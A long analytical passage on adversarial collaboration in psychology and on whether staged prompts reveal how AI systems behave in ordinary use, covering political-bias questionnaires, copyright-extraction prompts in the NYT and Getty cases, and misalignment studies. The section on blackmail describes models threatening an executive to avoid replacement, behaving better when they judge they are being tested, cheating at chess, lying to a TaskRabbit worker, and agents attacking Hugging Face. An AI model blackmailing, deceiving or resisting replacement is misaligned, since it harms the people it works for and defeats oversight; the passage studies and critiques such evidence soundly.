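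Another difference was hard to see in the published articles because they left out some details of the procedure. When assigning a goal, Latham's experimenter thanked the participant, named the company behind the study and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenter gave only a target score and a time limit. Latham and colleagues call these approaches "tell and sell" and "tell".

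Latham and colleagues planned two experiments, with two more if needed, and ran all four at the universities of Washington and Maryland. The instructions were the main cause of the contradiction. Assigned goals worked as well as jointly set ones when the experimenter tried to persuade participants to accept them, but worse when the experimenter only announced them. The researchers also found four other factors, including how difficult the goal was and whether participants had already set their own goal. According to SIOP, some of these affected commitment to the goal but not performance. The cultural explanation is harder to rule out, because all four experiments took place in the United States.

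Both psychologists had reported their earlier results correctly. Erez had compared participation with a curt order and Latham with a friendly request, but both had called the instruction an "assigned goal". Neither could easily have discovered this difference by reading the other's papers. The opponents still disagreed on some points and wrote separate commentaries, but the contradiction between their results had been explained.

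### Linda the bank teller

The name "adversarial collaboration" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and its best-known early example concerned one of his own findings. He and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Most people judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people made this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, because they judged probability by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

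Gigerenzer, whose experiments with German cities had cast doubt on overconfidence, argued that such errors shrink or vanish when the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that this mostly prevented the error when the same people estimated both the number of "bank tellers" and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", since they could notice that the first category includes the second. But when separate groups each estimated one of the numbers, the average estimate was still higher for "bank tellers and active feminists".

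Ralph Hertwig, a former student of Gigerenzer's, attributed the effect to the ambiguity of the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are either. Anyone who understood "bank tellers and active feminists" in this way would be right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. In an experiment in Munich, Hertwig found that the effect disappeared when he wrote "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" instead.

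For *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), the opponents Hertwig and Kahneman worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Both expected no conjunction effect with the wording "who are". They disagreed about a new phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which rules out the party-invitation reading but is less of a hint than "who are". Hertwig predicted that the effect would disappear with "and are", and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

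Each participant estimated only one of the quantities below, as a number out of 100. In the first and third experiments, they also answered filler questions about the number of people in other categories, such as high school teachers.

| Phrase in the Linda story | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
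| Joined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment found the effect with the wording "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, but also with "who are", where both men had expected none. A second story, about a troublemaker called James who might be an artist, a Republican or both, produced no effect with any wording.

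They had agreed that each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed the filler item, and the effect disappeared with both of his phrases but not with plain "and". Kahneman added five filler items and asked participants to rank all the categories first, and the effect returned with "and are". Each man's experiment produced the result he had hoped for. Separate publication would have given readers two papers with opposite conclusions, but because they published together, readers could see that the result seemed to depend on the filler items, which neither side had thought important at the start.

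The third experiment is the weakest of the three. It had about 40 people per group, and the difference of 8.5 between "and are" and "bank tellers" is only about 2.1 times its standard error. Its participants were also students at Berkeley, while those in the other two were students at Ohio State, so the filler items may not explain the whole change.

The opponents still disagreed after the experiments. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by the first and third. He admitted that the second had completely surprised him, and suggested that people think more analytically about a phrase when they have nothing to compare it with. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, but thought it explained the second experiment well. He pointed out that adding fillers had left the "and are" estimate almost unchanged (21.8 and 22.8) while lowering the estimate for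 bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3. He thought an experimenter could make the fallacy appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated the study with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a mixed outcome. The fallacy appeared again in the Linda story, with no support for the ambiguity explanation, but it did not appear in the James story. This favours Kahneman on the original question but also suggests that his effect depends on the story.

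The 2001 paper introduced adversarial collaboration as a new method. Four months later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published an *Erratum* (2001) apologising to Latham, Erez and Locke. They had learned from Locke that the method was "good" but "not new".

### The extra 15 IQ points

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes how he lost faith in a simpler version of the method. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they had discovered. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The experiment would produce that result, and within minutes she would explain why it was compatible with her theory. When she designed a test of his view and he lost, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem much cleverer when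 they have an unwelcome result to explain.

He didn't think this was dishonest. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory to a likely result, and they find it hard to see the small change to the theory that would accommodate a different result. Once they know the result, they can easily work backward to that change. They sincerely conclude that their only mistake was accepting the test.

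Mellers and colleagues published a protocol for designing a test together. Under it, participants should say in advance which results would change their minds, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter should record these statements to prevent later disputes about what was said. Everyone should accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another once the results are in. If the two sides disagree about unpublished data, the first study should include a replication that both accept.

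The protocol also covers what happens if relations break down. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. All participants sign the paper, but each side may write its own discussion, within a length limit that the arbiter enforces. The participants should work to deadlines, because delay makes conflict more likely. The arbiter has the deciding vote on where to publish, and should warn the journal's editors that demands for major revisions could be impossible to meet.

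Some of these rules came from bad experiences. The paper describes the work as more enjoyable than an exchange of replies, but Kahneman later recalled that it was sometimes quite unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. By the end, they had considerable respect for each other.

### What joint design adds to preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the cases or sampling rule, the predictions and the planned analysis before running the test. This makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report the one they like, or to present a lucky discovery as something they had predicted. But one side can still preregister a test that is unfair to the other.

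If Chen and colleagues had preregistered their all-prime test in 2023, it would have had the same flaw. A critic who had seen the plan would probably have asked for some composite numbers.

Kahneman thought that researchers introduce much of their bias at the design stage, when they intuitively pick experiments likely to support their view. An opponent pushes for experiments whose results could count against that view. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) argues that open-science practices can't fully deal with contradictory findings.

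Suppose a researcher's theory gives some result a 95% probability. She preregisters the prediction and it comes true. If she never asked her opponent, she may not know that the rival theory gives the same result a 90% probability. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should then raise the probability of hers only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%. If the two sides instead find a result to which her theory gives a 95% probability and the rival theory 20%, observing it would raise the probability of hers to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

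The opponent has also put the 20% on record. He may decide afterwards that it should have been 90%, and he may be right, but readers will know he changed his mind after seeing the result.

Joint design works better with preregistration. The psychologist Cory Clark, who helps scholars run adversarial collaborations, recommends in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries* preregistering the plan once both sides have agreed to the methods and analyses. She warns that adversarial projects are more likely than others to derail.

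### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role in this. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system are causally connected into a whole. Its supporters expect the relevant activity to be mainly towards the back of the brain.

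*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment that supporters of the two theories designed with a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium. Together they preregistered the experiment, including the predictions on which the theories differed and how they would interpret the outcomes. Dehaene and Tononi are among the paper's authors. Kahneman says that neutral laboratories collected the data in projects of this kind, and that some theorists found it disconcerting to give up control.

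The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures for varying lengths of time while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back, often not in the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Mostly at the back, with some information at the front |
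| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Areas at the back tracked the duration, and the second burst was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front with visual areas, briefly | Some synchrony between front and back, but no sustained synchrony at the back |

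Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results fit some predictions of each theory but substantially challenge both. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, the consortium's lead institution, wrote in *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) that the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

Supporters of integrated information theory acknowledged that their third prediction had failed, but counted the first two as successes and held that the same results supported their theory overall. However, the failed prediction concerned connections within a network, which are central to the theory, while one of the successes, lasting activity in visual areas, could also fit theories that put consciousness elsewhere. The two sides had agreed on the predictions without settling how much each should count, and the paper calls for a quantitative way to weigh them.

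The pictures were also always visible, which made the predictions easier to compare but the results weaker evidence about consciousness. Comparing seen pictures with unseen ones can show which activity goes with awareness. This experiment didn't make that comparison, so some of the activity at the back of the brain might reflect visual processing that would happen without awareness.

Kahneman predicted in his lecture that the project's theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He was only partly right, since the supporters of integrated information theory publicly conceded a failed prediction but didn't give up the theory.

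The worst of the quarrel began before the paper appeared. The consortium presented early results in June 2023. At the same event, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had bet that researchers would by then have found a clear neural signature of consciousness. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts the bet and treats the collaboration as support for Koch's concession. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a commentary by a consciousness researcher, describes this episode as a particularly low point.

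The signatories objected to press coverage that presented integrated information theory as a leading, well-tested theory. They also argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central ideas. Most of them had taken no part in the collaboration, so the theorists' agreement on the test gave them no reason to accept it.

### What the participants thought of it

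*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Of the 87 scholars contacted, from 18 projects, 29 replied. They came from 13 projects and included three arbiters. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, mainly because every choice of method needed discussion. Serious conflict was rare, and nobody considered the result worse than their other work. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances.

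Of the 29 people, ten (about 34%) reported that beliefs had changed, seven (24%) reported no change, and twelve (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so some of the ten may have been describing their opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough.

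Perhaps nobody reported an opponent's victory because the projects ended in something close to a draw. One arbiter of several projects thought both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand, and Kahneman said that all three of his experimental collaborations had messy results and that both sides had made wrong predictions. But the losers may also have been unaware that they had lost, or have ignored the survey.

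The survey can't show how often adversarial collaboration works. Everyone who answered came from a project that had led to publication or was nearly complete. Isch and colleagues knew of one failed project and contacted its members, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. They probably missed many other failures, because abandoned projects seldom produce a paper. Even among the 87 people they contacted, the share willing to try again could be anywhere from 31%, if all 58 who didn't reply would refuse, to 98%, if all of them would agree.

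The survey also relies on people's judgement of their own work. Two of its three authors, Tetlock and Clark, founded a project that promotes adversarial collaborations. It would be useful for somebody else to repeat the survey, though their involvement is no reason to doubt the figures.

### Cost and refusal

The psychologist Chris Ferguson has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations and likes the idea, but doubts that it can spread. In Clark and Ferguson's exchange with Lee Jussim, *Adversarial Collaborations*, he points out that in many fields the leading opponents have spent years trying to destroy each other, and calls it a fantasy that they would spend several more stressful years working together. In his experience, adversarial collaboration works best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong.

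Adversarial collaboration can be slow and expensive. Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, needed six or seven years to write one joint paper, and colleagues on both sides disliked the idea of their collaborating. The Templeton Foundation's five projects on consciousness cost a total of $20 million. Isch and colleagues reply that the extra effort comes early and may save time in peer review and later arguments. They still recommend the method only for well-defined disagreements between people with the right temperament.

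People who expect to lose have a reason to refuse. Kahneman once asked researchers who studied behavioural priming (for example, whether thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly) to replicate each other's results. Almost nobody accepted. He concluded that they believed their findings but weren't sure they could reproduce them. He also proposed a collaboration to two friends who had written an aggressive critique of his work, and one replied that a controversy would be more interesting.

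The method may therefore be least available in the disputes that most need it, where hostile camps don't agree on what would count as evidence. Ferguson adds a moral obstacle, which is that researchers who believe the other side's conclusions would lead to harmful policies have little reason to help produce evidence for those conclusions.

Jussim, a psychologist who has published arguments for adversarial collaboration, answers that he and Clark are describing how science should work, while Ferguson is describing how people behave now. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't make anyone more willing to collaborate. The practical suggestions are more useful. Clark wants journals, employers and funders to reward these projects, and Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main supporters decline. But the theory's best-known defender could then disown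 the test, as the signatories of the consciousness letter did. Publicly offering to collaborate has some value even if the other side refuses, though a refusal may only mean that someone is busy or distrusts the person who asked.

### Tests that both theories can survive

Opponents who must both approve a test may settle on one that threatens neither side's position. Each side can veto the experiments it fears and accept predictions about details it could get wrong without giving up its main claims. The 2023 open letter made roughly this complaint about the consciousness experiment. Isch and colleagues also accept that a single experiment can rarely decide between theories in a complex field.

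The 2001 protocol offers some protection, since participants have to name results that would change their minds. If nobody can name one, the arbiter knows before spending any money that the test is pointless. The consciousness experiment was also a real test, because both theories failed predictions that their own supporters had approved. But a failed prediction counts against a theory only as much as the theory depends on it, and the theory's supporters usually know most about that. An arbiter who understands the subject can ask them before the test whether they would keep the theory if the prediction failed.

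### Two sides out of many

A participant in the survey complained that the format suggests a question has exactly two sides. The consciousness project, for example, tested two theories, but the PsyPost commentary mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 biological theories of consciousness and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200. Such a test can show that one theory predicts better than the other even if both are false. It also draws attention to the two theories whose supporters found funding.

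Joint design may also give a fringe view more credibility than it deserves. The projects that Isch and colleagues identified include a collaboration between a sceptic and a believer in parapsychology. Giving both an equal say in the design doesn't mean that their views were equally likely to begin with. If someone gives a claim a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agreed test produces a result ten times as likely if the claim is true, the probability rises to only about 1%. Readers may remember that the two sides had an equal say and forget how unlikely the claim was before the test.

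Supporters of the method answer that most such disputes turn out to be about the conditions under which an effect occurs. In the goal-setting study and the Linda study, both sides were right under some conditions, and the joint experiments helped to show which. This answer works for theories about when something happens, but not for disputes in which one side is wrong. In those disputes, a format that encourages nuanced conclusions could make the mistaken view seem partly right.

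### What ordinary criticism does better

Kahneman hated published controversy. He thought critics usually attacked a caricature of the weakest argument and that hardly anyone conceded a point. Jussim strongly disagrees, and in the exchange with Clark and Ferguson he defends published criticism as the best way to correct the record.

Jussim's example is a review of research on political conservatives, which claimed that they rationalise inequality. According to Jussim, the studies behind the claim had shown only that conservatives were more accepting of inequality, not how they came to accept it. The review also argued that Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives because they tried to keep the power they had gained. No experiment could settle that argument, but a critic can answer it by pointing out that the same definition would make a conservative of any revolutionary who gained power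 and tried to keep it.

Kahneman's own best example of progress also partly supports Jussim. He said behavioural priming lost its standing even though its researchers never conceded. But they had turned down his proposal to replicate each other's work, and the rest of the field changed its mind mostly because of failed replications by outsiders, whom the priming researchers bitterly resented.

Published criticism and jointly designed tests are useful for different faults. Published criticism is quick, needs nobody's permission and works well when the fault is easy to see, as with an impossible puzzle or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out without Chen and colleagues' consent that all 500 numbers were prime, but the two teams would have had to work together to agree on better ones. Jussim himself supports Kahneman's proposal that editors should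 make critics and their targets try to explore their differences constructively.

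## Whether chosen prompts show how a system behaves in ordinary use

People who hold any of the four views can agree that a prompt written to produce a behaviour shows, if it works, that the behaviour is possible. They disagree about what else it shows. A critic may take it as a sample of what users will meet, while a defender may dismiss it as a trick that no user would try. Both are making a claim about ordinary use, where the rate of a behaviour depends on two things:

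rate in use = the sum, over all situations, of (how often the situation arises) × (how often the system does it in that situation)

A staged test measures how often a system behaves a certain way in a given situation, usually for one situation or a few. It doesn't measure how often those situations arise in ordinary use. Suppose a model does something harmful in 90% of runs of a situation that arises in one conversation in a million, and something else harmful in 1% of runs of a situation that arises in one conversation in ten. The first result is more striking, but users will encounter the second behaviour about 1,100 times as often.

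Disputes over political leaning, blackmail and copied text have all turned on this difference.

### Political leaning

In the Political Compass Test, people agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers began giving the test to language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *More human than human* (2023), Motoki, Neto and Rodrigues had ChatGPT answer the questions as itself, and then as a supporter of one party or another. Its own answers were much closer to those it gave as a Democrat than as a Republican, and the researchers concluded that it leaned left.

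Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 the same 62 statements, and it declined to give an opinion on 52 of them. They attributed the difference to the paper's prompts, which offered multiple-choice answers and used another technique to make the model choose one. Users who ask ChatGPT about free markets don't normally do either.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed earlier work with the Political Compass Test and found that most of it forced models to pick one of the listed answers. When they stopped forcing the models, the answers changed substantially. They also found that answers depended on how the prompt forced a choice and how it paraphrased the statement, and that answers changed again when the models could reply at length. A score from one version of the test may therefore reflect the format as much as the model.

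Researchers still use the questionnaire. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, and cites work by David Rozado, who found that models lean in the same direction on a range of political questionnaires. Rozado's finding makes it less likely that the left-wing scores come from one test's peculiar wording. But if the other questionnaires also make models choose from a list, agreement among them can't show what models do when nobody makes them choose. The paper accepts this limit and asks readers to treat its results as positions on the questionnaire, not as unconstrained political reasoning.

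A forced answer can still be informative about ordinary use. Some users do demand a one-word reply, and a tendency that appears only when a model is forced to choose might also affect which facts it includes in an essay, though someone would have to read the essays to test that guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a chatbot's political bias may not exist independently of the people who use it. Suppose a model refuses to state opinions but writes better campaign speeches for one party than for the other. Students who ask it to explain an election would see no bias, but speechwriters would see a lot. To calculate an overall figure for bias, researchers would have to weight the two groups by how much they use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that researchers need to observe real use, and proposed that companies publish reports on it or that researchers collect real conversations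 themselves.

By late 2025 developers were measuring something closer to ordinary use. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded to range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and let its models answer freely. Another model graded the replies for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, particularly those with a liberal slant. OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias.

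For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in political side, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for its Republican counterpart. It then checked whether each model answered both requests with equal thoroughness and willingness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

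These tests resemble ordinary requests much more than a questionnaire does, but the developers still chose the topics, the wording and the standard. Anthropic used equal treatment of both sides as the ideal in its test, and someone who thinks the evidence on a question favours one side could reasonably object to that. Both companies graded their own products with their own models, although Anthropic repeated its grading with GPT-5 and got similar results.

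OpenAI's 0.01% is the only one of these figures about real use, and it needs careful interpretation because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. The same 0.01% is also 100,000 replies in every billion, so a critic and a defender could both quote OpenAI's estimate correctly.

The questionnaire results and the developers' results are compatible. A model can choose left-wing answers when it has to choose, usually decline when it doesn't, and write equally good arguments for both parties. People who argue about whether it "is left-wing" often disagree about which of these behaviors matters.

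### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues of what AI agents (models that can take actions as well as answer questions) might do if their goals conflicted with those of the company using them. The study's best-known scenario puts a model in charge of email at an invented company, with the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The messages show that an executive called Kyle plans to replace the model that afternoon with a system that has a different goal. They also show that Kyle is having an affair, which the model could use to threaten him, although nobody tells it to do so.

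The researchers first built the scenario for a Claude model operating a simulated computer, then rewrote it as plain text to test 16 models from several companies. In the text version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the conflict between goals and the threat of replacement, no model used blackmail.

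Critics charged that the researchers had engineered the result, and Anthropic's own supplementary material gives them a good deal of support. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic acknowledges there that the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal, put the model under strong pressure and encouraged blackmail in other ways. An affair, an imminent replacement and an obstructive executive would rarely appear together in a few emails at a real company.

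Anthropic did not claim that its scenarios showed how models behave in ordinary use. It described the options in them as deliberately limited, and expected real deployments to offer less harmful alternatives. In its summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, Anthropic said it knew of no similar case in real use of its own or other companies' models. On this reading, the study shows that models from every major developer can choose blackmail without being told to, which is worth knowing before companies give agents more freedom.

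Evidence that the researchers worked hard to produce the blackmail doesn't refute the claim that Claude can blackmail someone. It does refute the idea that Claude has a 96% chance of blackmailing its user, because that figure comes from repeated runs of a single story.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, object to the contrived story. They also distinguish capability from "propensity", an agent's tendency to attempt something. A study can show that a model is able to write a blackmail message while giving little evidence of its propensity to do so in less contrived circumstances. They think much research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, blurs this distinction.

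Judging an AI system by its responses to chosen prompts has been compared with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such moments as evidence of grammar. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to find the same in a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

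Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in the use of anecdotes about AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf. Definitions can also be too generous. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to cheat, when it could simply have been a bad move. (The same study had good evidence against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games.)

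Summerfield and colleagues also want comparisons that rule out more ordinary explanations. Many tests give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task at all costs and shutting down when told, and researchers report that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such a test with a harmless scenario, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, conflicting instructions explain the original result, and there is no need to describe the model as resisting human control.

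This is good advice, but it applies only partly to the blackmail study. Lynch and colleagues ran a comparison without the conflict or the threat, which ruled out the possibility that models blackmail anyone whose secrets they find, but not the possibility that the models recognised a familiar kind of thriller and supplied the expected ending. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray people on stage is little evidence of how he will behave at home.

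In another version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the acting explanation, since one might expect more blackmail when the model treats the scene as fiction. It is also a reason to doubt staged tests that appear to show a model is safe, because a model that detects the staging may behave better than it would in ordinary use. But the researchers only sorted runs by what the model wrote, so something else may have influenced both its statement and its choice.

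In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can harm a real organisation without authorisation, which a test using an invented company could not show. However, it happened during an evaluation, did not involve blackmail, and does not show how often agents cause such harm in ordinary use.

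### The New York Times's prompts

The same argument has arisen in copyright litigation. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and attached to its complaint 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of its articles almost word for word. The prompts generally gave the model the opening of an article and let it continue.

In a court filing in February 2024, OpenAI accused the Times of hacking. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and had prompted the model with parts of the same articles it wanted reproduced. The Times answered that it had only used OpenAI's product to look for evidence of copying.

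If OpenAI's count was right, the printed examples came from at most 1% of the attempts, though the Times may not have printed every success. That low share matters little to the claim that GPT-4 had memorised the articles, because a model can't reproduce several hundred words of newspaper text by luck, so a few clear cases are enough to show it. The share matters much more to the claim that ChatGPT takes readers away from newspapers, because hardly anyone who already has the start of an article would retrieve the rest this way.

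### Twenty million conversations

Testing the second claim required evidence about real users, which OpenAI had. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the news organisations asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT logs that OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI offered 20 million as "surely more than enough", and the news organisations accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. It argued that the rest were irrelevant and that producing them would invade users' privacy.

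Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's defence relies partly on fair use, an American legal rule that allows some copying without permission and depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original. Conversations that reproduce nothing can still show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the logs protected users' privacy well enough.

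The order also makes sense statistically. If OpenAI had handed over only the matches, its choice of keywords would have determined which conversations the plaintiffs saw. The search might have missed a close paraphrase or a summary that covered the whole story, and the plaintiffs could not have checked how many relevant conversations were missing.

OpenAI has since used the sample in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, in a brief of 23 October 2026, the company said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 15 to 36 outputs, or between one in 1.3 million chats and one in 560,000.

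This is strong evidence that ChatGPT users rarely received copied articles, if the sample is representative and the expert's search was thorough. It is weaker evidence that the total number of copies was small, because the same rate would give about 12,000 verbatim outputs in every ten billion chats. The number of matches found also depends on how long a matching passage must be and which articles the expert searched for. Outsiders can't fully check it because the full brief is under seal and the public version is redacted.

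The date of the chats also matters because OpenAI introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, and an average across chats from before and after the filter could hide a large change. For example, if a tenth of the 20 million chats had come from before the filter and all 24 copies had been among them, the earlier rate would have been one in about 83,000, ten times the average. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter.

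A random sample is also only as good as the records it is drawn from. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence about its training data and logs. OpenAI's spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), and accused the New York Times of trying to invade users' privacy as its case weakened. The penalties could have included a ban on using the 20 million chats as evidence, and OpenAI opposed the request in August, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. OpenAI denied breaking an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its ability to search its records. If many logs were missing, and they differed from the rest, a random sample of what remained would still be misleading.

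The court had not decided the main question by early November 2026. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were still waiting for that ruling.

### Getty's prompts before an English judge

An English court has examined a claimant's prompts in detail. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about copied pictures. It still claimed, among other things, that Stable Diffusion infringed Getty's trade marks by producing images with imitations of the watermarks Getty prints across its photographs.

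In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first had to decide whether Stable Diffusion had ever produced an image with a Getty watermark for a real user. Getty had to show, for each version of the model and each of its two brands (Getty Images and iStock), that at least one person in the United Kingdom had probably received such an image. It didn't have to prove how often this happened.

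Getty's experiments used four kinds of prompt. Some were captions copied from its website, and others were captions reworded by ChatGPT. A Getty witness, Ms Varty, invented prompts that loosely followed the style of the captions. She also wrote a few short prompts with the phrases "news photo" or "vector art", which she thought might produce watermarks. The older versions of Stable Diffusion produced watermarks for all or most of the four kinds. Two newer versions, SD XL and 1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts, although other tests for the case yielded one watermarked image from SD XL and three from version 1.6.

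The two sides' technical experts agreed on most of this. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the experiments an "adversarial attack", but said he meant no criticism. He considered them valid as "a proof of existence". Getty's expert, Professor Farid, accepted that the experiments could not show how likely a watermark was. Both thought that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Varty confirmed that she had only wanted to produce watermarks, and that she would still have used a prompt that produced them if the pictures were ugly or absurd.

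Getty argued that its prompts were nevertheless realistic, since someone might paste in a caption to get a similar picture without paying. Its evidence came from its own image generator, where 690 of 470,000 prompts (about 15 in 10,000) shared five or more consecutive or matching words with a Getty caption. The parties also had a random sample of 10,000 prompts from users of the two newer versions of Stable Diffusion. Getty had agreed to the sampling method and picked the three dates sampled. The sample contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which the judge considered too trite to have come from Getty.

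If Stable Diffusion's users had copied captions as often as Getty's customers did, a sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing so few matches. This strongly supported the judge's finding that the two groups behaved differently. Getty complained at the end of the trial that the sample was too small, but the judge held Getty to the method it had accepted.

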